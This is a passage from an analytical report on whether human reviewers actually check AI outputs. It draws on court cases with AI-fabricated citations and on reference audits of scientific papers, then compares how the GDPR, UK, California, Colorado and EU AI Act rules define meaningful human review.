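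Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara County complaints, depending on its settings. The Stanford researchers then calibrated their method on filings from Charlotin's database and found signs of AI-assisted drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints they examined. But complaints mostly set out facts and cite few cases, so even a perfect detector run on them would not show how many briefs were AI-assisted.

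AI-hallucinated citations in state courts probably have a low chance of being recorded. *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material* (March 2025), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, pointed out that state trial courts hear the overwhelming majority of American cases but that their opinions rarely reach Westlaw. Only one of the 11 opinions came from a state trial court. By June 2026, about 720 of the 1,058 American cases in Charlotin's database were federal, according to UNC Law Library. State cases may involve fewer briefs with citations, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

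### Why a falling count does not mean better review

The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit (2026) wrote in February that the problem "shows no sign of abating", despite news stories, training courses and pleas from judges. Robert's quarterly counts have since fallen, from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Late additions may raise the most recent figures.

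Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools. If he is right, a smaller share of drafts now contain a fabrication, and the count would fall even if lawyers checked no more carefully than before. He also told Robert that he does not think there are "that many cases, all things considered", which is reasonable given how many documents courts receive. But a court can see few bad filings either because reviewers are careful or because the software rarely errs, and an oversight mandate depends on how often reviewers catch a bad draft.

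### Audits of scientific papers

The obvious remedy is to check every citation in a random sample of briefs, but nobody seems to have published such an audit. *Pro Se Automation* drew a random sample of 1,600 federal complaints filed between 2019 and 2026, but tested them for AI-generated text, not false citations.

Researchers have checked references on a large scale in scientific papers, where software can match them against large indexes. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. For PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles, they used a 10% random sample. Some references fail to match for innocent reasons, such as formatting errors, so the researchers used the failure rate from before chatbots became common as a baseline and counted only the excess. By August 2025 the excess was 0.27% of references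 in PubMed Central, 0.39% on the preprint server arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts working papers in social science and law. Most of the affected papers contained a few invented references among many real ones.

A second audit, published in *The Lancet* in May 2026 by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues, covers much the same biomedical archive but found far fewer fabricated references. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports 4,046 among 97.1 million. Zhao and colleagues estimate about twice that many for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone. The Topaz team counted references that its system classed as fabricated, with 91% precision, while Zhao and colleagues estimated a statistical excess. The rate therefore depends heavily on the method, even when the total number of references is known.

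Both audits show a steep rise. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports the Topaz team's finding that one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

Smaller audits also point to a rise in fabricated references. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) checked every paper from three leading language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found nearly 300 with at least one fabricated reference, half of them at the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) checked suspicious references in computing education papers by hand and confirmed that 30, in 14 papers, were fabricated. In the proceedings of the field's SIGCSE symposium, the number of fabricated references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

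These rates per paper don't show how often authors check their references, because nobody can count the invented ones that authors deleted before submitting. The audits do measure how many invented references get past later checks. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent references pass arXiv's moderation. They also tracked 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained after editing and peer review.

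That is a very high miss rate for qualified people, but arXiv's moderators do not systematically audit reference lists, and peer reviewers mostly concentrate on the science. The figure probably reflects what happens when nobody is assigned to check references, as in *Lacey*, more than how often people miss errors they are looking for. Corrections after publication are even rarer. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged remained uncorrected, and that most people "assume someone is checking".

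### Whether qualifications and colleagues help at all

Qualification, power and liability do not guarantee a check, but there are hints that they help. Self-represented people brought 16.8% of federal civil cases in fiscal 2025, according to *Pro Se Automation*, yet they account for 308 of the American entries for that year, against 208 for lawyers. If the federal proportion held everywhere, self-represented people would have about seven times as many entries per case as lawyers.

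The true ratio could be very different. State courts may have a larger share of self-represented people, who may also use AI more and often cannot afford a commercial legal database. Lee warns that the British figures do not establish comparative error rates, and the same is true of the American figures.

The scientific audits offer similar evidence. Zhao and colleagues found that papers by larger teams had lower rates of fabricated references, and that affected papers had last authors who had published less before 2023 than those on comparable papers. The finding on team size contrasts somewhat with *Lexos*, where five people signed but none checked the citations. Large teams may differ in other ways, such as using AI less, but a few notorious briefs do not show that a second reader is useless.

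### From citations to harder outputs

The last step of the argument extends the evidence from citations to outputs like hiring scores and credit decisions. Zhao and colleagues extrapolate in a similar way. They regard science as close to the best case for catching fabrications because it has good indexes, strong citation norms and several layers of review. They expect similar errors to be more common and harder to detect in legal filings, government reports and clinical records, but they did not measure this.

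Unchecked AI errors are easier to detect in court filings than in hiring. An opposing party can prove that a cited case does not exist, and a judge can then fine the lawyer who cited it. If a recruiter accepts an inaccurate hiring score without checking it, the rejected applicant usually can't prove the error, and the recruiter may never learn of it. Reviewers have less reason to check when they expect no one to notice a skipped check, and they learn less when their mistakes go undiscovered.

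These cases may also be a poor guide to how assigned reviewers behave. The lawyers mostly used the AI tool themselves, or worked with someone who did, and checking its output used up some of the time it had saved them. A bank employee whose job is to review loan refusals does not gain from the tool's speed in that way and is paid to check. But the employer does gain, and may set a quota that leaves no time for a proper review. The employee could therefore check more or less carefully than the lawyers did, depending on how the employer organizes the work.

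The difficulty of a decision may improve human review as well as impair it. Looking up citations is dull, while deciding whether to reject a family's loan application might hold a reviewer's attention better, at least until the work becomes repetitive. Court records can't show whether it does, and experiments on automation bias test this more directly.

Review was also nominal in most of the citation failures. Reviewers are clearly more likely to make mistakes when an output is harder to check, but it is much less clear that they are less likely to check it at all.

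Harder checks don't always produce more errors, at least when software does the checking. Liu and colleagues put known errors into excerpts from real appellate briefs and had AI agents search for them. GPT-5 caught 95% of the altered quotations and 83% of the misstated holdings, but only 53% of the wrong page numbers. A person with the opinion open would probably find the page numbers the easiest of the three to check.

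The claim "at least as often" therefore does not follow. The cases do show that a qualified reviewer who can refuse and who risks a penalty may still skip a check that takes a few minutes, and that this has happened hundreds of times in American courts alone. Legislators have no comparable record of failures to consult for hiring or credit decisions, so those who rely on qualifications, the power to refuse and penalties in these areas would need another way to find out whether reviewers check.

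## Human involvement as the line between automated and human decisions

Data protection law treats decisions about a person more strictly when they are solely automated, meaning made without meaningful human involvement. A French law of January 1978 barred courts from basing decisions that assessed someone's behaviour solely on automated processing. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the rule from that law to a European directive of 1995 and then to Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018.

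### How Article 22 works

Article 22 covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a welfare benefit has a legal effect. The regulation's preamble gives two examples of decisions with similarly significant effects: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention.

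A company may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or consent must also let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

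Under Article 22, the company owes the person none of this if the decision is not "solely" automated. Involving a loan officer after the score is produced and before the loan is refused can therefore take the decision outside the article's restrictions.

### Token reviewers and influential scores

Human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if it is meaningful, according to guidelines that the Article 29 Working Party, then the group of European data protection authorities, adopted in October 2017 and revised in February 2018. An organisation therefore cannot avoid the rule by employing someone who approves every score without assessing it. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

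The Working Party also read Article 22 as a prohibition that binds companies whether or not anyone complains, rather than as a right that people have to invoke. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article to change that reading. The proposal does not seem to have become law, since in mid-October 2026 Rijo mentioned it only in passing and still described the original Article 22 as the rule in force.

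The decision-maker is harder to identify when the software and the person belong to different companies. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, sells scores to lenders. A bureau can argue that the bank makes the decision, while the bank can argue that its loan officer does. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-634/21 that a score can be an automated decision if the bank or landlord who receives it relies on it heavily. Rijo notes that this brought credit bureaus within Article 22 as well as lenders.

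The bureau then can't point to the bank's loan officer to show that the decision was a human one. That depends on how closely the outcome follows the score, and a person who nearly always goes along with the score changes little. However, neither the guidelines nor the ruling sets a percentage. A bank that refuses 95% of low scorers probably relies heavily on the score, but it's much less clear whether one that refuses 60% does.

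### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for unlawful automated decisions made between 2018 and 2022. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's software had temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. The French regulator CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) says these counted as automated decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention".

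Uber has appealed. It told Reuters that its policies include human reviews, as Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. In the Euronext copy of the story, Uber also denies ever having automated permanent deactivations.

That part of the dispute is about whether a person was involved at all, so the case may do little to clarify how much a person has to do. Another platform trying to avoid such a fine might conclude that having someone click "confirm" is enough.

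### The United Kingdom's new test

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles took effect on February 5, 2026 and do not apply retroactively, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

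The Act also made it matter less whether a decision counts as automated. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator at the time, as describing a change from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". Organizations may now automate most significant decisions if they provide the safeguards in Article 22C, though tighter limits remain for sensitive data. Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance* describes these safeguards as including transparency, human intervention and a way to challenge the decision. Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

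The word "meaningful" does not tell an employer what a reviewer has to know or do. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft of March 31, fills the gap with five criteria. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
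- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The draft applies these criteria to every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. A person must review each decision before it takes effect, and the organization should keep a record of how the reviewer was involved. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as human involvement.

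One of the ICO's examples requires less of the reviewer than this list suggests. An automated clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and an HR manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO treats this as meaningful involvement but does not say whether the manager checked that the clock was right or asked the employee for an explanation. A manager who only reread the figures might appear to qualify.

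The guidance was apparently still not final in mid-November 2026. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on May 29. In August, Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's new statutory duty to produce an AI code of practice* (2026) called the guidance "not yet final", and an undated ICO timetable lists it as being drafted, with publication due in "Winter 2026". The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on September 30, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). On November 13, *AdTech 3.0* (Information Commission's Office, 2026) still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

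Even the final version will not bind courts. Arnold & Porter note that a separate statutory code of practice will carry more weight, since courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases.

### California's three-part definition

California also uses human involvement as a boundary. Its privacy regulator finalized rules on automated decision-making technology in July 2025, and businesses must comply with them from January 1, 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. A business that uses such technology for a significant decision must notify people beforehand, let them opt out and give them access to information about the decision. A business with a qualifying human reviewer avoids these duties.

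Section 7001(e) sets three conditions for human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, must review and analyze it together with other relevant information, and must have the authority to make or change the decision.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B*, which records the agency's replies to public comments, shows commenters on both sides trying to move this line. Some wanted it to be enough for a reviewer to be equipped to analyze outputs "when appropriate", without looking at each result. The agency refused, though it confirmed that the reviewer need not examine "all" information. Others feared that the "bare minimum" of involvement would be enough. They proposed requiring that reviewers have sufficient authority, resources and time, and pointed out that reviewers often rely too much on automated systems.

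The agency rejected that proposal too, replying that the duty to analyze the output already includes "devoting the necessary time and resources" to the task. This interpretation is helpful, but a business that reads only the rule will not see it, because the definition does not mention time. The agency also insisted that a business cannot "self-certify out of coverage". That is legally correct, but a business will still be the first to judge its own reviewers, and the agency may never review that judgment.

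### Colorado's different approach

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* uses human review differently. The governor signed it on May 14, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Colorado rewrites its AI law* (2026) describes it as a substantial rewrite of the state's 2024 AI law that takes effect on January 1, 2027.

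The Colorado law applies when an automated output "materially influences" an important decision, such as one about a job, a home, a loan or medical care. The output must be more than a minor factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. The law then applies even if a person makes the final decision, so an employer can't avoid it by adding a reviewer.

After a decision goes against someone, that person can seek a remedy by asking for "meaningful human review", which the law defines in more detail than the California rule does. The reviewer must be trained for the task, have authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and consider the relevant primary evidence that is available. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the output's intended use, limitations, types of input and main factors. To counter automation bias, the law also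 says the reviewer must not "default to the system output".

That last condition will be hard to enforce, because a reviewer who agrees with the software 98 times out of 100 may be deferring to it, or the software may be right that often. The right to review is also heavily qualified, since the company has to offer it only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Colorado's attorney general must adopt rules on these rights by January 1, 2027 and will enforce the law. Consumers cannot sue under it.

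Companies in Colorado still have an incentive to play down the software's role, but they have a reason to argue that the score hardly mattered rather than that a person was involved, as a company in California might. Colorado's law also exempts some tools that only summarize or organize information for a person to review, as long as they do not produce a score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. But a summary without a score could still influence the decision, for example by leaving out an applicant's explanation for a gap in employment.

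### What the three tests mention

| Element | UK (ICO draft criteria) | California (section 7001(e)) | Colorado (SB 26-189) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a real review | Takes the decision outside Articles 22A to 22D | Takes the use outside the rules on automated decisions | Answers a request for review, while the law applies anyway |
| Knowledge | Yes, including the system's logic and limitations | Yes, how to interpret and use the output | Yes, with training and information on limitations and main factors |
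| Authority | Yes, to alter the decision | Yes, to make or change it | Yes, to approve, modify or override it |
| Timing | Yes, before the decision takes effect | Not stated | After an adverse outcome, on request |
| Records | Yes, of how the person was involved | Not in the definition | Yes, of compliance in general, for three years |
| Minutes available | No | No, though the agency says analysis includes the necessary time | No |

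All three tests cover knowledge and authority, but none sets a minimum review time or a maximum number of cases. This is understandable because a parking permit and a mortgage need different amounts of attention. An employer could still appoint a trained manager with full authority and give them 600 applications to review in one afternoon. The manager would meet any requirements in a job description, and the review would fail only because there was too little time for each application.

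### What the ICO found in recruitment

The ICO found something similar when it looked at how employers hire. It spoke to more than 30 employers, who took part voluntarily (SCL, *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment*, 2026). The conversations took place between March 2025 and January 2026 (Chambers, *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*).

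The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports evidence that employers were in practice using hiring tools to make solely automated decisions, though most of the employers thought the tools only supported decisions. Typically, the software scored each candidate's suitability, and a hiring manager looked at the scores on a dashboard and picked people for the next stage. Managers often seemed unlikely to look at the scores or answers of candidates near the bottom.

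The ICO illustrates this with a tool that marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager can see every candidate's answers and was trained to review all the scores. In practice, the manager concentrates on the greens, may look at some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them.

The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated even though a person made each one. Its test is whether someone really influences the decision or just applies the system's result without considering whether it was appropriate. The manager could have read a red candidate's answers and overruled the score but didn't consider it, so the score decided the outcome. The manager's position is much like that of Joe and Kula in *Lexos*, who could have read the briefs that carried their names.

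On this view, one hiring round can contain both kinds of decision. Green candidates get a human decision and red candidates get an automated one, even though the same manager handles both on the same dashboard. An employer therefore can't classify its whole process once. It has to know what the manager did with each application, and many of these employers could not show that. Candidates who were wrongly given a low score most need a second look, but they are rated red and so are the least likely to get one.

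These findings come from thirty-odd volunteers rather than a random sample, and employers who agree to talk to a regulator may well be more careful than the rest. The ICO does not report how many candidates managers wrongly rejected. It cites a survey by the background-checking company Zinc in which 37% of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals reported automating rejections entirely.

### The cheapest reviewer who passes

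If human involvement exempts a company from the rules on automated decisions, the company has a reason to look for the cheapest person who will count as involved. The ICO lets employers either involve someone meaningfully in the decision about every candidate or automate the decisions and provide the safeguards. A simple example shows why some employers might do neither.

Suppose a tool scores 1,000 job applicants. The figures below are assumptions, and the second option would also involve some work on notices and explanations.

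| What the employer does | Assumed effort | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| A manager glances at each score | 10 seconds for each of 1,000 applicants | About 3 hours |
| The software decides and a manager reconsiders on request | 30 minutes for each of 50 requests | 25 hours |
| A manager reviews every application properly | 10 minutes for each of 1,000 applicants | About 167 hours |

Having a manager only glance at each application is by far the cheapest option if nobody finds out. Legally, it is no better than full automation, so an employer that relies on it without safeguards is breaking the rules. But the employer's paperwork would show that a trained manager with full authority rejected each candidate. To detect the problem, a regulator would need to know how long the manager spent on each application or how often the manager disagreed with the score.

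Reviewing every case properly takes more time than the safeguards here because few applicants ask for reconsideration. If a third of them did, the two would take the same time. An employer that expects few requests therefore has little financial reason to review every case properly, even if it is willing to obey the law.

Some evidence suggests that companies lean towards the exempt label. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's impact, reports that 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data, and 10% of large ones, said in 2024 that they used automated decision-making. The ICO notes that many organizations instead call their systems "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics", and infers that many systems keep some human involvement.

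That inference looks too generous given the recruitment findings, where employers who used the same label often had no meaningful human involvement. The same caution applies to a survey the ICO cites, in which 84% of organizations using AI said they check its outputs and 67% reported significant checking. Most employers in the recruitment study also believed their managers were really involved.

None of this proves that the exemption caused the weak review. A hiring manager with hundreds of applications would be tempted to skip the low scorers under any law, and some employers may have misunderstood the rules rather than deliberately evaded them. Several commenters on California's rules claimed that businesses had used minimal human involvement to avoid New York City's law on hiring algorithms, but the agency's summary includes no figures.

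### Whether a right to object protects people better

The alternative is to focus less on reviewing every case and to give people good ways to challenge the result. The UK has moved partway towards this approach. The strongest argument for it is that the person affected often knows something the reviewer doesn't. Uber's software suspended some drivers for apparently taking unnecessary detours. An employee looking at the same map might agree with the suspension, but the driver would know if the road had been closed. Reviewing 50 objections that come with reasons is also easier than reviewing 1,000 scores that don't.

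Suppose that 40 of the 1,000 applicants in the example deserved to go through and the tool rejected them. A glance that catches 5% of these mistakes would rescue two people. If a quarter of the 40 objected, and a manager who looked properly put 60% of those cases right, six people would get through. Proper review of all the applications, at the same 60%, would rescue 24. In general, review on request does better than review of every case when:

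share of wronged people who object × share of their cases put right > share of mistakes that routine review catches

The first term, the share of wronged applicants who object, is the weak point. If only 5% of them objected, review on request would help about one person, fewer than the glance would. Many rejected applicants never learn that software scored them, or have already moved on to the next application. Those who do object may be the more confident or better advised applicants, not the ones the tool treated worst.

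Good notice can raise that share. Under the Colorado law, a company has 30 days after an adverse decision to describe it in plain language, including the technology's role, and to explain how to ask for a review. In Europe, the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 (case C-203/22) that companies must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied to reach an automated decision. A company that claims a trade secret must submit the claim to the competent authority or a court and can't just refuse to answer. Rijo describes how an Austrian court applied the ruling three months later and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

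Objections also come only after the decision has taken effect. A suspended driver earns nothing through the platform until someone looks at the case, and by the time a rejected candidate's application is reconsidered, the job may have gone to someone else. A manager who reconsiders cases on request can also be just as perfunctory as one who glances at dashboards. When a decision is hard to undo, a real check before it is made is much more valuable than a right to object later.

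The comparison is less favourable to weak review than it appears from the numbers, because under the European and UK rules weak review can also deprive people of their right to object. An employer that believes its manager is meaningfully involved has no reason to offer the safeguards for automated decisions. The red candidate then gets no proper review beforehand and no invitation to request one later, and would have to find out that the manager only glanced at the case to show that the law required more. Colorado avoids this by giving people the right to request review whether or not a person took part in the original decision.

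## Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Under data protection law, a company can avoid the stricter rules by involving a person. Under the EU AI Act, human involvement is mostly a requirement instead. Companies have to arrange human oversight for certain AI systems, even if a person makes the final decision.

The Act classes two groups of AI systems as high-risk. Some are safety parts of products that already need outside approval, such as surgical robots. The others serve purposes listed in Annex III, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples.

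The Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which develops a system or places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it professionally. For example, a software company that sells a CV-scoring tool to a bank is the provider, and the bank is the deployer. Article 14 mainly covers what the provider builds, and Article 26 covers what the deployer does with it. Neither article applies yet, because legislators postponed both in July 2026.

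### What the provider must build

The first paragraph of the law, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them "effectively" while they are in use. The second requires that oversight aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse the provider could reasonably foresee. An example might be a recruiter who treats a score as the final decision when the provider meant it as one input among several.

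The third paragraph requires oversight measures to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

The fourth lists five things that the system must enable the people who oversee it to do:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected results
- remain aware of automation bias
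- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

For a CV-scoring tool, this might mean a warning that the tool is less accurate for people with career breaks, a display of what lowered a candidate's score, and a button that lets the recruiter move the candidate up anyway. The provider only has to do this "as appropriate and proportionate".

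The paragraph lists what overseers must be able to do, but doesn't require them to do it. A provider must make it possible to override a score, for example, but nothing in the paragraph obliges anyone to look at one. It also concerns oversight of a system, which is not quite the same as reviewing each output. A bank could argue that an analyst who watches monthly refusal rates and can switch the tool off is overseeing it, even if no one reads the individual files. The British regulator's draft guidance on automated decisions is stricter, since it treats any decision that nobody looked at as having no human involvement.

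### Two people for a biometric match

For remote biometric identification, such as software that compares a face on a camera feed with a database, Article 14(5) does require a check of every result. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Article 12 also requires the system's logs to identify those people, which it does not require for other high-risk systems.

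The word "separately" addresses the problem in *Lexos*, where five lawyers signed and each left the checking to someone else. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 30% of false matches. If the two work independently, 9% of false matches get past both, but if the second simply follows the first, 30% do. The real figure will probably fall between these, because both checkers look at the same blurred image and the same lookalike will tend to fool both.

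The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Governments can therefore drop the check in settings where an error would be especially serious, since a false match can get someone arrested or turned away at a border.

### What the deployer must arrange

*Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision, states the staffing duty briefly. Deployers must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and keep any logs they control for at least six months.

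This duty falls on the organization, not on the reviewer. Under Rule 11 in the American federal courts, by contrast, LoDuca was personally answerable because he signed the filing. An employee who approves every credit refusal without reading it does not personally breach Article 26. Whether the bank does depends on what a court takes the word "necessary" to require. A lawyer who practises alone would be both the deployer and the reviewer.

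| Matter | Provider | Deployer | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Must enable reviewers to understand the system and interpret its output | Must choose people with competence and training | How much they need to know |
| Automation bias | Must enable reviewers to remain aware of it | Not mentioned | Whether a warning is enough |
| Authority | Must make it possible to override or stop the system | Must choose people with authority | Whether a reviewer may need a manager's approval to override |
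| Time | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, unless it is part of "support" | Minutes per case and cases per day |
| Review of each output | Must provide for a two-person check of biometric matches | Must not act on a biometric match without that check | Whether anyone must look at other outputs one by one |
| Records | Must build in automatic logs | Must keep the logs | Whether the logs show what the reviewer did |

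Time is the most serious omission here too. The best argument against an employer that gives its reviewers too little time is that "necessary support" includes it, since a manager can't use training or authority on a file they have no time to open. That seems the natural reading, but no court has had reason to confirm it because the duty doesn't apply yet.

The provider could also set the review time. It may specify oversight measures for the deployer, and the deployer must follow the instructions for use, so those instructions could require ten minutes of review per application. Few providers will want to include this requirement, because it would make their tool harder to sell than tools without it. The deployer could also object that Article 26(3) preserves its freedom to organize its own resources when it carries out the provider's measures.

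### Whether the Act would reach the citation failures

The American cases lie outside the Act, so the useful comparison is with a lawyer in Vienna who does what Schwartz did.

That lawyer's chatbot would normally not be a high-risk system. Point 8 of Annex III covers systems intended for use by a judicial authority, or on its behalf, to help it research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. A lawyer for one of the parties is not a judicial authority, and providers of general chatbots do not usually intend them for judges. The same chatbot would normally also fall outside Annex III if a consultant used it to draft a report for a ministry.

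The Act comes closer to covering judges who publish rulings with invented citations. A research tool built for courts would be on the list of high-risk systems. But the classification depends on what the provider intends, and a clerk who asks a general chatbot for precedents is using a system that was not sold for that purpose. Under Article 25, an organization that changes the purpose of a general system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. This might apply to a court that formally adopted a chatbot for legal research, but it would be hard to apply to one clerk's informal use.

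Even a tool made for judges might be exempt under Article 6(3), which covers systems in the Annex III areas that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only perform a preparatory task. The provider decides this for itself before the product goes on sale, and no authority has to approve the decision first. A legal publisher could therefore claim the exemption by arguing that finding cases is only preparation for judging them, though this argument is weak because point 8 specifically names legal research.

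Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, see a wider gap in the exemption from high-risk status. One of the conditions for the exemption is that the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". But software that officially only supports a decision can still sway the person who makes it, and the Act's provision on automation bias applies only to high-risk systems. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest requiring providers to address automation bias before they claim the exemption.

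The gap is narrower for hiring and credit than this criticism suggests, because an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, and scoring candidates is profiling. The July 2026 amendments reduced what an exempted provider must enter in the EU's public database, but the provider must still document its assessment and show it to the authorities on request.

Article 14 could have helped Schwartz if it had applied to his chatbot. The provider would have had to make the system's limitations understandable, which would have meant correcting his impression that it was a search engine. A link from each citation to the text of the decision would also have helped. But it is hard to see how better design could have helped LoDuca, who did not open a single case.

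### The weaker duty of AI literacy

The AI literacy duty in Article 4 does cover the lawyer in Vienna, because it applies to the providers and deployers of all AI systems, including general chatbots. It has applied since February 2025 and originally required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, replaced this with a duty to take measures that "support the development" of AI literacy. Under the new article, nobody has to guarantee a specific level of literacy for any individual. The legislators' stated reasons were that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organization and burdened smaller companies in particular.

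A small law firm could probably comply by sending its lawyers on a short course. The old wording might not have achieved much more, since Williams didn't check her citations in *Withers* despite training and a firm policy.

The amendments did not change Article 26(2), so deployers of high-risk systems still need competent, trained reviewers. However, the Act's preamble describes their competence as including "an adequate level of AI literacy", and a deployer could now cite Article 4 to argue that it need not guarantee any such level. A court should probably reject that argument, because Article 26(2) is more specific and concerns the people on whom the safeguard depends.

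### What counts as reviewing a published text

The most precise account of human review under the Act comes from guidance on labelling AI-generated text. Under Article 50(4), which has applied since August 2, 2026, a deployer that publishes AI-generated or AI-manipulated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI was involved. The deployer is exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. Human review also provides an exemption under Article 22 of the GDPR.

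The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define human review as a "deliberate examination of the substance" by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. The review must at least include checking the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor can approve, alter or reject the text on substantive grounds, including factual accuracy and the trustworthiness of its sources.

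The Commission also lists what does not count:

- checking spelling or grammar
- having an editorial policy
- running an automated review
- approving the text without really engaging with it

The exemption lapses if someone uses AI to make a substantive change after the review. This is sensible because checking an earlier version gives little assurance about the revised text, as shown by the case of the Maryland partners who ran documents with citations through an AI revision tool.

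Many of the reviewers in the citation cases would fail this test. LoDuca and Cranford checked little more than the grammar, and even Cooper, who read the *Lexos* briefs in full, did not check the facts.

Their filings probably would not have needed a label, though, because a brief is addressed to a judge and meant to persuade, even if the public can read it. The guidelines also place a consultant's advice to a client on regulatory compliance outside the rule.

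A consultant's report that a ministry publishes is more likely to be covered. The consultancy that used the AI would be the deployer and would have to label the report or review it properly, at least if it knew that the ministry meant to publish it. Under the guidelines, a company that commissions an advertisement with no control over whether the agency uses AI is not a deployer, and the same reasoning would seem to excuse the ministry.

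Article 50(4) doesn't require anyone to remove a fabricated citation. A publisher that skips the review must label the text as AI-generated, which at least gives readers a reason to check the sources. If the publisher wrongly claims to have reviewed the text and omits the label, readers lose that reason to check.

### When the duties begin

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to Annex III systems from August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, officially Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (European Parliament, 2026), moved the date to December 2, 2027, and set August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the regulation appeared in the Official Journal on July 24 and took effect on July 27, six days before the original deadline. The legislators said they acted because technical standards were late and member states had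 been slow to set up their authorities.

For many systems, the high-risk duties will start even later, if at all. If a provider lawfully placed a system on the market before the new date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model, so the provider can keep selling new copies. An employer that buys an unchanged 2027 hiring tool in 2029 would therefore have no duty under Article 26(2) to appoint a competent reviewer for it.

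How much this matters depends on what counts as a significant change, since companies update software constantly. Systems intended for public authorities, which probably include research tools that courts already use, have a final deadline of August 2, 2030.

By August 2, 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law already protects people at least as well as the Act. It can then limit the Act's requirements for those products, including the human oversight rules in Article 14.

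### Whether awareness of automation bias is enough

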